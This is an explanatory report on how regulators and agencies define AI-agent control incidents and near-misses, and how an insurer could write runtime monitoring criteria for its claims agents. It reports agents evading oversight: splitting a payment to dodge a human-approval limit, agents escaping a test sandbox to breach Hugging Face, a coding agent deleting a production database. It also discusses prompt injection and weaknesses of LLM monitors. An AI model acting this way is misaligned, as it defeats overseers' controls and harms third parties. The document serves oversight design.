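In practices published on 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA instead define a "control incident" by what the agent did, whether or not harm followed. The agent must have taken significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions must have compromised a policy, control or security measure. The operator must have imposed that measure to define the scope of the task or to keep humans in charge, but policies can be implicit. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

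A "near-miss" is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. If an agent starts looking for a way around its payment limit and a monitor stops it before any money moves, no law in the table would require a report. The agencies would still want the organisation to examine the event because it may reveal a weak control.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed. The agencies treat an action as "instructed" if it results from an adversarial prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material the agent reads) or from a model that someone has intentionally backdoored. The National Law Review calls "uninstructed" the critical qualifier and reads the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The exclusion separates agents that follow an attacker's instructions, which need better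 protection against hostile text, from agents that ignore their limits unprompted, which need better controls or a different model. Existing cybersecurity definitions can cover the excluded attacks.

The exclusion is hard to apply in monitoring, though, because a monitor usually flags an action before anyone knows its cause. An insurer that flagged only suspected control incidents would have to decide, before investigating a strange payment, whether an attacker had caused it. The definition is therefore more useful for sorting confirmed incidents after a review than for choosing what to review.

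The ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say they may also apply to deployers. After making any legally required reports, organisations can voluntarily share incidents and near-misses with centres at NIST and the NSA. The National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. This is plausible, but lawyers made the prediction soon after the practices were published, and courts have had little time to test it.

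The word "significant" is also hard to apply. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring among the areas for future work. Two companies could therefore disagree about whether the same action was an incident.

Binding law covers near-misses even less. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act never mentions them, though the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, does so in three measures on assessing and managing risk. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reporting as of April 2026, although international aviation rules provide for investigating near-misses without assigning blame. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information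 on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting risk incidents and sharing near-misses.

### Two events against the definitions

An insurer's agents might pay the wrong claimant in any given week. In July 2026, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face in one of the most widely discussed AI incidents of the year. The definitions treat these two cases as follows.

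| Definition | Payment to the wrong claimant | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident, high-risk systems | No | No |
| EU serious incident, general-purpose models | No | Disputed |
| State critical safety incident | No | Probably not |
| US control incident | Depends on the cause | Yes |
| US near-miss | Possible if someone stops the payment | No, because an incident occurred |

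If the insurer's agent sends the 340 euros for the spoiled food to a stranger, the payment is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. But Articles 26(5) and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, and paying household claims is probably not a high-risk use. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system whose intended purpose matches none of the uses in the Act's Annex III cannot be high-risk under that annex. Under the same guidelines, however, linked agents are assessed as a whole, so if the claims agent were part of a larger system for pricing individual health insurance, the insurer could not avoid the rules by presenting the agent as a separate product.

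Even in a high-risk system, a loss of 340 euros would hardly count as serious harm to property. The state laws don't apply either, because the insurer has not developed a frontier model and nobody has died. Data-protection law could still require a notice if the agent sent the policyholder's details along with the money.

Under the American definition, whether the payment is a control incident depends on its cause. If the agent misread a digit in the account number, it made a mistake while doing what it was told. A single small payment would be unlikely to qualify as "significant", even though the agent arguably broke an implicit policy of paying only the claimant and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident. If a receipt contained hidden text telling the agent to pay the stranger, the exclusion for attackers would apply.

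The 9,000-euro claim that an agent paid in three parts is a stronger candidate, even though the money went to the right person. Nobody told the agent to split the payment, and doing so bypassed a control meant to bring in a human. It would be a control incident if the insurer judged it significant, although it would have caused no harm under the EU definition. If a handler had noticed the plan and stopped the agent before the first payment, it could have been a near-miss.

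The bank's list of payments would look the same whether a misread digit or a hidden instruction misdirected the 340 euros. The reviewer could tell which happened only from the stored text of the receipt, so an insurer that deletes it early may be unable to classify the event. Most of the insurer's 20 bad tasks a week would probably be errors on this scale, and it could have a thousand of them in a year without having to report any under the AI Act or the state laws.

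### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could attack computer systems when the agents left the test environment and gained unauthorised access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, OpenAI says that it neither instructed nor foresaw this, and that it learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face disclosed it. Hugging Face did so on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

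The breach meets every part of the definition of a control incident that NIST, NSA and CISA published three months later. OpenAI had told the agents to attack targets in a test, but that instruction did not cover an attack on an outside company. The agents compromised the boundary that defined their task, and the effect on a third party was clearly significant. Even if the definition had been published before the breach, it would not have required OpenAI to report anything.

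In California, the trigger closest to the breach would be the one for models that deceive their developer. But an agent can escape from a test environment without deceiving anyone, so the breach alone would not meet this trigger. None of the known effects came near death, injury or $1 billion in damage. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition, which New York and Illinois essentially share.

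Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 of the EU AI Act required the breach to be reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that it did not, and calls for better information-sharing requirements. Fischer and Presta likewise think the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it led to none of the four harms listed there. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

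The disagreement is possible because the Act and the Commission's guidance use different tests. Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a cyberattack counts only if it leads to one of the four listed harms. The Commission's guidelines and template treat a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself, so the Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies under them. But the guidelines are not binding, and a template can't add a fifth harm to the Act. Someone relying on the Act alone would have to show that intruding on Hugging Face's servers and taking its credentials amounted to serious harm to property, and the Act gives no measure of "serious".

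The Act also exempts the testing of models before they reach the market. One of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased, so OpenAI could have argued that the exemption covered at least that model. But the Code of Practice that OpenAI signed also treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, so OpenAI may have promised to report something that the Act did not require it to report. OpenAI informed the AI Office, which has since opened an investigation.

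This uncertainty leaves much to the company's judgment, as two other incidents show. OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although Hennis finds no clear match with any of the four harms. It filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Hennis notes that companies have a commercial reason to read the threshold narrowly, since filing can look like a confession. To weaken that incentive, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

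### Testing the triggers on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues examined whether criteria like these would catch real incidents. They began with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI law and from fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor applies these in order, starting with whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within scope. The rest cover dangers that need immediate escalation, links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversibility and near-misses. The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, issues an alert to share information, or discards it.

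The researchers applied this sequence to ten documented incidents. At each step they asked whether the evidence available at the time would have triggered escalation, then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change. Five incidents led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear part, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent.

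In one discarded case, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting. The case did not meet the criteria because AI had not caused the shooting. A scheme based on harm caused by AI can therefore miss a company's failure to act on conversations its systems have flagged.

Gomez and colleagues chose the test's ten incidents and judged them by their own criteria, so they did not measure how often the EU or California rules miss an incident. They base their criticism of those rules on their reading of the legal texts alongside the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some steps differently.

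The test required considerable judgement when harms lacked a category. The severity scale had no suitable descriptions for psychological distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Two incidents depended on these harms: sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, and signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking among roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users. Both scored 3 out of 5 in several categories. Escalation required a score of at least 4, and the scale had no way to combine scores, but the paper records both incidents as escalated because the assessors considered each group of cases in aggregate. They seem to have relied more on their view of the whole pattern than on the written scale.

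This problem would also affect an insurer. If its agents repeatedly sent distressing letters to bereaved policyholders, there might be no financial loss, and a severity scale based on payments would give every letter the lowest score.

The EU and California rules also tend to assess incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with DORA, which requires financial companies to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. They say its thresholds include 100,000 affected clients or a financial impact above 100,000 euros. Suppose a faulty release of the claims agent underpays 3,000 policyholders by 40 euros each. None of them suffers serious harm, but the total is 120,000 euros. A rule that combined the cases would reveal the fault, provided the insurer's log recorded which release handled each claim.

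Some harms continue without a clear beginning or end, so it is hard to say when an "incident" has happened. For these, Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal rate of harm and escalating when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This requires an agreed description of each harm and enough data to establish the normal rate. Each developer currently chooses its own categories, so developers' figures can't easily be combined or compared.

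A single company may lack the information to recognise a problem, even if its criteria are good. A model developer might see its model give dangerous assistance but never learn what the user did next, while the people who see the damage may not know that AI contributed to it. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes a related criticism of the Commission's draft guidance, arguing that it assumes a single system and a single occurrence. The paper cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination.

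Gomez and colleagues think developers could reveal some of these patterns by sharing anonymised data. But they conclude that even complete data from every AI developer would not have exposed one group of Russian influence campaigns in the sample, which intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered. No reporting duty in the table would require insurers to compare their payments and find an account that several of them had paid.

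## Writing an operator's own criteria

Most of the insurer's 20 bad tasks a week would trigger no legal duty to report, so the insurer needs its own criteria to find them. It can derive these criteria from the agent's mandate, which sets out what the agent may do and for what purpose. The claims agent's mandate is to settle household claims under the policy and to get a handler's approval for any payment above 5,000 euros.

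### From mandate to criteria

The insurer starts by listing the actions the mandate permits, such as the six that settled the freezer claim. For each action, the insurer works out whether it could undo a mistake, what the mistake could cost, and how the agent could use the same tool outside its mandate.

Payments and letters are the hardest of an agent's actions to undo. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but probably not after a thief has emptied the account it was sent to.

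An agent that opens an unrelated customer's medical letter has exposed private information, but a ranking by reversibility alone would put this action near the bottom because reading a file changes nothing. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists access to sensitive data as a separate factor in how much harm an agent could do. It also covers the likelihood of a mistake, which depends on how freely the agent chooses its steps, how complex the task is and how much outside material the agent encounters. Singapore updated the framework in May 2026 with more guidance on multi-agent risks, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

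The insurer then has to turn each concern into a test. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) looks for criteria specific enough that a human auditor could give a verdict from the record alone. "Payments must be appropriate" would fail this standard. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for writing rules that software enforces on agents. Its rules have a useful form: a trigger, a condition that is either true or false, and a response. For a changed bank account, the trigger is a payment request, the condition is that someone changed the account in the past 30 days, and the response is to hold the payment. Because the condition must be true or false, the insurer has to replace "recently" with a number.

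Each criterion also needs a severity level, which determines what happens after a flag:

- **Level 1:** the agent continues, and a reviewer looks at the task within a week.
- **Level 2:** the agent continues, and a reviewer looks at the task within one working day.
- **Level 3:** the harness holds the action until a person decides.
- **Level 4:** the harness blocks the action, stops the task and alerts the security team.

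A flag's severity reflects how harmful the problem would be if it were real, not how likely it is to be real. Most flags for changed bank details are false alarms, but the insurer still holds the payment because a theft would be hard to reverse.

The insurer's rule set might look like this. The numbers are first guesses for the insurer to adjust after testing.

| Criterion | What raises a flag | Detector | Severity and next step |
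|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment limit | The agent requests a payment above 5,000 euros | Fixed rule | 3: a handler approves or refuses it |
| 2. Changed bank account | The agent requests a payment to an account that someone changed in the past 30 days | Fixed rule | 3: a handler rings the policyholder on her old number |
| 3. Split payments | The requested payment brings the total for the claim above 5,000 euros, and no handler has approved that total | Fixed rule using earlier actions | 3: a handler reviews the whole claim |
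| 4. Shared payee | The account has received money for two unrelated claims in the past 90 days and does not belong to an approved repair firm | Fixed rule using other tasks | 3: the fraud team investigates |
| 5. Unrelated customer's file | The agent tries to open the file of someone who has no part in the claim | Fixed rule | 3: a handler decides whether the agent needs it; 4 if the agent tries another |
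| 6. Tampering with controls | The agent tries to change its permissions, instructions or log | Fixed rule | 4: the security team investigates |
| 7. Unclear refusal | A letter refuses a claim without giving the reason or explaining how to complain | Language model | 2: a handler checks the letter and corrects it if necessary |
| 8. Unusual task | The task takes more actions than 99.9% of past tasks of the same kind | Anomaly detection | 1: a reviewer reads the log |

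Putting these rules in the agent's instructions would not replace the checks. Pitis and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models followed more than 90% of instructions when given one, but less than 60% when given six. They also cite a coding agent that deleted a company's production database in April 2026 despite explicit instructions against destructive operations.

### When the verdict depends on earlier actions

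An agent that pays a 9,000-euro claim in three parts never breaks the payment limit. To catch it, the insurer has to judge each payment in light of the previous ones. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general form for such rules, which they call policies on paths. A path is the sequence of steps that an agent has taken so far in a task, and each policy *j* is a function:

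πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, Pᵢ is its path up to step *i*, and s is its proposed next action. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy, although most practical policies return only 0 or 1. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce a past decision.

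Ordinary access control is a special case of the function that considers only the agent and the type of action. Since the claims agent may use the payment tool, access control returns 0 for every payment, whatever the agent has done before. Instructions in a prompt don't fit the function, because they make a bad action less likely but don't evaluate it.

For criterion 3, the function adds the requested amount to the earlier payments on the claim. It returns 1 if the total exceeds 5,000 euros and no handler has approved that total, and otherwise 0. The three payments then produce these results if no handler intervenes:

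| Requested payment | Total on the claim | Criterion 1: payment limit | Criterion 3: split payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 euros | 3,000 euros | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 euros | 6,000 euros | 0 | 1 |
| 3,000 euros | 9,000 euros | 0 | 1 |

The harness holds the second payment, after 3,000 euros have gone out. If the handler finds that the insurer owes 9,000 euros and approves that total, the remaining two payments can go ahead. If she approves only 6,000, the harness releases the second payment and holds the third.

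When a policy requires human approval for payments, the approval has to state the total amount it covers. An example policy in Kaptein and colleagues' paper flags an external action by a high-risk agent if no human approval appears earlier in the path. Taken literally, this policy would let a single approval cover every later payment in the task. The paper notes that a policy must specify what an approval permits.

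A path also ends with its task, so if someone reopens the claim the next day as a new task, the new path contains none of the earlier payments. The insurer therefore keeps a running total for each claim in the shared record Σ, along with the number of claims paid into each account for criterion 4. Updating these figures after every payment takes much less computation than rereading the log. But two agents paying the same claim at the same moment could both pass the check using the old total, so the harness should lock a claim while a payment is pending.

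Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of all policies into one score, the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

vᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats the policies as independent, but a changed bank account and a shared payee may be signs of the same fraud. The paper lists such interactions as an open problem. Another is that nobody yet has enough labelled records to check whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation, as it should. The insurer can avoid both problems by using rules that return only 0 or 1 and following the most severe rule that raises a flag.

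The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and it illustrates its ideas with a product from Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work. Its formal definition is therefore more useful to an insurer than any claim about how well such a system performs.

The checking software can fail too. Where a regulator requires the checks, Kaptein and colleagues would block all agents until the software is working again. The insurer might hold payments and letters but let its agents continue reading receipts.

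### What each kind of detector catches

Fixed rules need no language model, so they cost almost nothing to run, and they give the same answer every time. But they can miss cases their author did not foresee. For example, a thief who waits 31 days after changing the bank details will get past criterion 2.

Statistical anomaly detection compares a task with past tasks and flags the outliers. IMDA gives the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median. If a freezer claim normally takes ten actions and one takes sixty, the insurer can notice the difference without a rule about its cause. The method needs several weeks of history and probably a new baseline after each release of the agent.

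Anomaly detection misses harm that looks ordinary. A payment of 340 euros to a thief is the usual size and takes the usual number of steps. It can also miss slow drift, because each change stays within the normal range. An anomaly flag doesn't explain what is wrong, so it leaves much of the work to the reviewer. If tasks stay similar to past ones, criterion 8 will flag about 100 a week even when nothing has gone wrong.

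A language model can judge meaning, such as whether a letter explains a refusal. Running one on every action is expensive, and Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. A model that reads a conversation can also overlook a forbidden action. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found this in a study of 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes for an airline and a shop. In one episode, an agent cancelled a reservation when the airline's policy required it to refuse. The conversation ended politely, and the language model judging it passed it.

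Two people labelled 120 of the episodes and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed a record against the policy. The standard judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even when given the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger model passed 6. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also wrongly marked most of the episodes the agent had handled correctly as failures. The judges were consistent. The standard judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of episodes.

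A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one had occurred. The rule had a large advantage, though, because it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether to expect a change. An insurer has no answer key for live claims, but it can use its own records as a partial substitute. For example, it can refuse any payment if the policy was not in force on the date of the loss. Im's results support using rules and records to check payments and file access, and keeping language models for questions that require reading.

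### A study of 52 written criteria

Pitis and colleagues trained a small language model, VFM, to check an agent's output against many written criteria. VFM processes the context and output once, then classifies each criterion separately as satisfied, violated or not applicable. Adding a criterion therefore can't hide a violation of another, but it does add another chance of a false alarm.

The number of criteria can be large. Pitis and colleagues used a language model to estimate that about 2,100 legal provisions applied to a New York City chatbot that advised businesses. For their own test, they derived 52 criteria from five sets of rules:

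| Source | Criteria |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50, on transparency | 9 |
| GDPR, Article 13, on what organisations must tell people about their data | 14 |
| US Regulation Best Interest, on advice from brokers | 9 |
| US health-privacy rule on notices to patients | 11 |
| PCI-DSS, a security standard for card payments | 9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed about 50 candidate criteria for each source, and Claude Opus 4.6 consolidated them into the final 52. Each is a yes-or-no question about one property, worded so that "yes" means compliance. Some apply only under certain conditions; for instance, a question about whether a response discloses that AI wrote it does not apply to data passing between two programs. VFM checks only the questions it receives, so it can't detect a breach of a duty that the two Claude models left out of the criteria. Pitis and colleagues leave to future work a general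 method for validating the translation of law into questions.

Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the test conversations and their correct answers. The researchers trained VFM on 130 conversations covering the first three sources, then tested it on 60 others. VFM gave the correct verdict 88.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5.4, a much more general model that had no training on the task. The comparison favours VFM because it could learn from its training examples when each criterion applied, whereas GPT-5.4 had to infer this from the question.

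VFM's accuracy fell to 77.7% on 40 conversations about healthcare and card payments, which introduced the last two sources of criteria. GPT-5.4 scored 75.5%. About half of the verdicts concerned criteria from the three familiar sources, so VFM's score does not measure its accuracy on new rules alone.

The official answers contained errors. After two other models audited them, three of the paper's authors labelled a sample of 75. Once they knew when each criterion applied, all three disagreed with the official answer on 5 items, and two disagreed on 4 more. Up to 12% of the official answers may therefore be wrong, which is close to VFM's error rate on the main test.

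Real conversations were harder. The researchers also tested VFM on 50 real calls about insurance benefits, where it checked, for example, whether the assistant had asked for a reference number. VFM flagged 75% of the violations, and 82% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.4 flagged 86%, but only 60% of its flags were correct.

VFM marked 19% of violations in the real calls as satisfied, compared with 5.6% in the main synthetic test. The two tests also used different criteria, so the synthetic conversations may not explain the whole gap. But the training results suggest that the synthetic cases were too easy. VFM's score on synthetic insurance calls stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on real calls kept rising.

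Having a person review the verdicts VFM was least confident in barely helped, because it was at least 90% confident in its verdicts on most of the violations it missed. Reviewing the least certain 30% of calls raised the share of faulty calls with at least one flagged violation from 84.7% to 87.4%.

A larger model helped more on DynaBench, a set of hand-written dialogues in which each faulty dialogue breaks exactly one rule. VFM picked the three rules most likely to have been broken and passed them to the larger model. Together they had an F1 score of 0.946, which combines the share of faulty dialogues caught with the share of flags that are correct. The larger model on its own, checking all the rules, scored 0.922.

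The best wording for a criterion depends on the model that will apply it. An earlier configuration of VFM scored 0.850 on DynaBench with each rule split into separate questions, but only 0.727 with one question per rule. The larger model did better with the original rules than with the split questions. If the insurer used VFM for criterion 7, it should ask separately whether the letter gives a reason and whether it explains how to complain.

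VFM is fast enough for live use. With about 4,000 tokens of context, it checked 30 criteria in 0.16 seconds and 1,000 in 1.8 seconds on one data-centre processor. The insurer's million weekly actions average about 1.7 a second, so checking 30 criteria on every action would take about a quarter of one processor's time. Full-context records would take longer, since 200 kilobytes of text is far more than 4,000 tokens.

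Pitis and colleagues recommend VFM for monitoring and for escalating cases, but not for enforcing rules on its own. They tested only English text and did not test agents that try to fool the verifier. If VFM performed as well on refusal letters as it did on real calls, the insurer would still miss about a quarter of the faulty letters.

### Testing, approving and retiring criteria

The insurer should test a new criterion on past logs before using it on live claims. The test shows how many flags the criterion raises and whether it catches the tasks staff have already confirmed as bad. Criterion 5, for example, might flag nearly every water-leak claim because the agent has to open the neighbour's file. The insurer could then treat a neighbour named in a claim as part of that claim, and test the revised criterion on logs from weeks it did not use when writing the exception.

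Past logs can show the insurer only the problems that somebody found. The insurer can add invented cases, such as a claim with three split payments, but the insurance-call results show why it should not rely on them alone. Old logs also can't show how an agent will react when the harness holds a payment. The agent might look for another way to complete the task, such as issuing a voucher.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies in flag-only mode first, in which the software evaluates live actions and records the results but does not intervene. The insurer can use this period to look for combinations of rules that would stop too many legitimate claims. It should also confirm that each check receives the information it needs. Im tested three safeguards meant to prevent forbidden changes and found no significant reduction in those changes. In the episodes Im traced, the safeguards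 rejected valid requests because the summary they were given omitted details such as the order status and whether the customer had proved her identity.

A well-designed check doesn't have to reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that running fixed checks before an agent acts can improve both safety and task success, because the checks stop changes the agent could not have recovered from.

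Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of templates, so compliance staff can set an amount or a time period without programming. Each change to a criterion should create a new version with a date, a reason and the name of the person who approved it. The log should record which version applied to each action. For criterion 7, the version must also identify the language model and its prompt, since changing either can change the verdict even if the criterion's wording stays the same.

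IMDA suggests that senior leaders define the permitted uses of agents and the escalation process, product teams handle implementation and monitoring, and cybersecurity teams set the minimum security controls. At the insurer, the claims manager could propose a criterion and the fraud and data-protection teams could comment on it. Final approval should come from someone whose targets do not depend on how quickly the company settles claims. In an emergency, the security team could tighten a rule immediately and seek approval afterwards, but loosening one should always require approval first.

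The insurer can retire a criterion when the agent loses the tool it concerns or when another rule covers the same cases. A lack of flags is not enough reason to retire one, because criterion 6 might flag nothing for years and still be worth keeping. Before removing a criterion, the insurer can return it to flag-only mode for a few weeks and check whether the remaining rules catch the same tasks. It should keep the old text as long as it keeps the logs that refer to it, so a reviewer can see why the harness released a particular payment.

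## Dividing the criteria between regulators and operators

The insurer wrote all eight criteria itself. Most of them protect its money, so it has good reason to write them well. But criterion 7, which flags unclear refusal letters, may cost it money, because a policyholder who knows why her claim was refused and how to complain is more likely to get the decision reversed. An insurer might leave that criterion out without outside pressure. A regulator would probably include it, but would be less likely to think of criterion 4, on shared payees.

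### Three arrangements

Regulators could write all the criteria, operators could write them under a general duty to monitor, or regulators could set a minimum and let operators add to it.

| | Regulators write the criteria | Operators write them under a general duty | Both write some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Poor; regulators rarely see an agent's tools or logs | Good | Good, if regulators confine themselves to harms they can recognise from outside |
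| Incentives | Regulators care about harm to customers but don't pay for false alarms | Good where the operator bears the loss, poor where someone else does | Regulators can cover the losses that fall on others |
| Comparability | High | Low | High for the regulators' criteria only |
| Speed of revision | Months or years | Days | Days for the operator's criteria |
| Ease of gaming | Operators can design their agents around a published rule | Operators can leave out awkward problems | Both remain possible, but reported harm can expose a missing internal criterion |

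Companies can know far more about their own operations than regulators do. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes an American company's drug factory in Australia. Headquarters usually sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, and they stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. This is only one factory, but a regulator that had to understand every operator's agents would face the same shortage of time and people.

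Operators can also revise their criteria faster than regulators can. If thieves start waiting out criterion 2's 30-day period for changed bank accounts, the insurer can extend it to 60 days the same afternoon. A regulator would have to consider how the change affected every other insurer. Such work can be slow. For example, the European Commission apparently still hasn't finished its guidance on serious incidents.

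The developer, which knows the model best, could also write the criteria. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, would let developers decide whether a model is safe enough to release but give the final say over each action to the organisation that authorises it and bears the consequences. This division is sensible because a developer doesn't know the insurer's contracts or approval rules, although Wang uses it to promote his own scheme for certifying agents' actions. But the operator bears only some of the consequences. When an agent wrongly refuses a claim, the policyholder goes without the money. Wang's reasoning therefore supports giving someone who represents policyholders a say in the criteria.

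### The case for making companies write their own rules

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules prescribe the means, such as a particular check on payments, while performance-based rules prescribe the result, such as a maximum number of misdirected payments. Management-based rules require the company to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them. The paper recommends management-based rules where companies differ too much for one technical rule and regulators can't easily measure the results.

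Both conditions often apply to agents. A hospital's agents use different tools from an insurer's, and a policyholder may never learn that an agent misread her receipt. But some results are easy to recognise, such as a death or a large loss of money. Regulators can write the criteria for these results and leave the other criteria to operators.

Companies won't necessarily study a risk just because they are well placed to do so. Coglianese and Lazer model the choice in two stages. Studying the risk costs C, and carrying out the resulting plan brings a net payoff M, which can be negative. The law can impose an expected penalty P₁ for not planning and P₂ for planning but not following through. In simplified form, a company that knows M in advance will plan and follow through if both of these conditions hold:

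M − C > −P₁

M > −P₂

Suppose the insurer spends 20,000 euros developing the criterion for changed bank accounts, which then saves it 100,000 euros in stolen payments. Both conditions hold without any penalty, so no law is needed. Suppose the study of refusal letters also costs 20,000 euros, but clearer letters lead the insurer to pay another 150,000 euros in successful claims. The expected penalty for ignoring the faulty letters must then exceed 150,000 euros, and the expected penalty for never looking for faults must exceed 170,000. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine for never looking must exceed 1.7 million euros. Coglianese and Lazer think cases that need both penalties are probably the most common.

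Ayres and Braithwaite propose a stricter version called enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite first set out in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). Each company writes its own rules, public-interest groups can comment on them, and a regulator approves them or sends them back. An independent compliance group inside the company enforces the rules, and government inspectors audit that group. Breaking the rules becomes an offence. If managers overrule the compliance group, its director must tell the regulator or face prosecution.

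American coal mines already worked partly this way, with owners submitting their own plans for supporting the roof. After a roof fall killed a miner, an official of one company received 60 days in prison for ignoring an approved plan. Ayres and Braithwaite would still have regulators set some limits. They want a single national limit on coal dust, for example, because local deals would be too dangerous.

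Approving every operator's criteria would take a lot of staff. American mine regulators spent about three person-days on each request to vary a safety standard. At that rate, approving one set of criteria for each of 10,000 operators would take 30,000 person-days, or a year's work for about 136 people. The operators would then revise their criteria, perhaps within weeks. Inspecting a sample of the criteria already in use is more practical.

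### A general duty: Australia's AGT.8

The Australian Government's technical standard for AI leaves most of the choice of criteria to the organisation running the agents. Statement AGT.8 requires government agencies to continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. The standard lists thirteen things this "may include", such as goal drift, the sequence of an agent's actions, failed tool calls and attempts to poison an agent's memory. Agencies "should" also set up a control tower, a central system that shows which agents are running and what risks and costs they create.

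Only the duty to monitor is mandatory. The list gives the example of an agent that is not allowed to delete emails or audit logs, but each agency decides whether to check for that, what to flag and who responds. AGT.8 sets no thresholds and does not require agencies to report to anyone outside.

This flexibility suits a government whose agents might answer letters in one department and search for tax errors in another. It also makes compliance hard to judge. One agency could monitor processor use and response times while another checked every change to a citizen's record. Both could claim to monitor continuously, but their figures would not be comparable. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors struggle to enforce vague duties consistently, and that some may let companies exploit the ambiguity.

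Adding detail has a drawback because, as Coglianese and Lazer note, companies may come to treat optional guidance as binding and lose the flexibility it was meant to preserve. An agency could work through AGT.8's thirteen suggestions without ever asking what its own agents might do wrong. As a compromise, regulators could make certain topics compulsory and let operators word the criteria. American rules on chemical accidents similarly require written procedures for eight matters, including start-up and emergency shutdown, but let each plant write its own.

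### A mixed regime: algorithmic trading

In algorithmic trading, computer programs decide when to place orders for shares and other investments, and at what price. EU law gives every trading firm the same duties and has each firm design its own controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder, including trading by clients who use the firm's code. The controls must include real-time alerts and checks before an order leaves the firm.

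Firms choose much of the method. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation, a firm must set out how it will develop and test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. Article 9 requires a self-assessment and a validation report every year. The assessment covers the firm's algorithms, governance and plans for keeping the business running, and must address at least the criteria listed in an annex, according to the text on Better Regulation. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies identified in the report. AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, provides a template that follows the regulation article by article, which makes assessments easier to compare.

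A separate law, the Market Abuse Regulation, requires firms to report orders and transactions that they reasonably suspect of involving insider dealing or market manipulation. Suppose a program places thousands of orders and cancels them seconds later. The cancellation rate might trigger the firm's own alert, and an analyst would then look for an innocent explanation. The firm must report the orders if the analyst reasonably suspects that someone was trying to create a false impression of demand. If the program was merely faulty, the firm corrects it and has nothing to report under this law.

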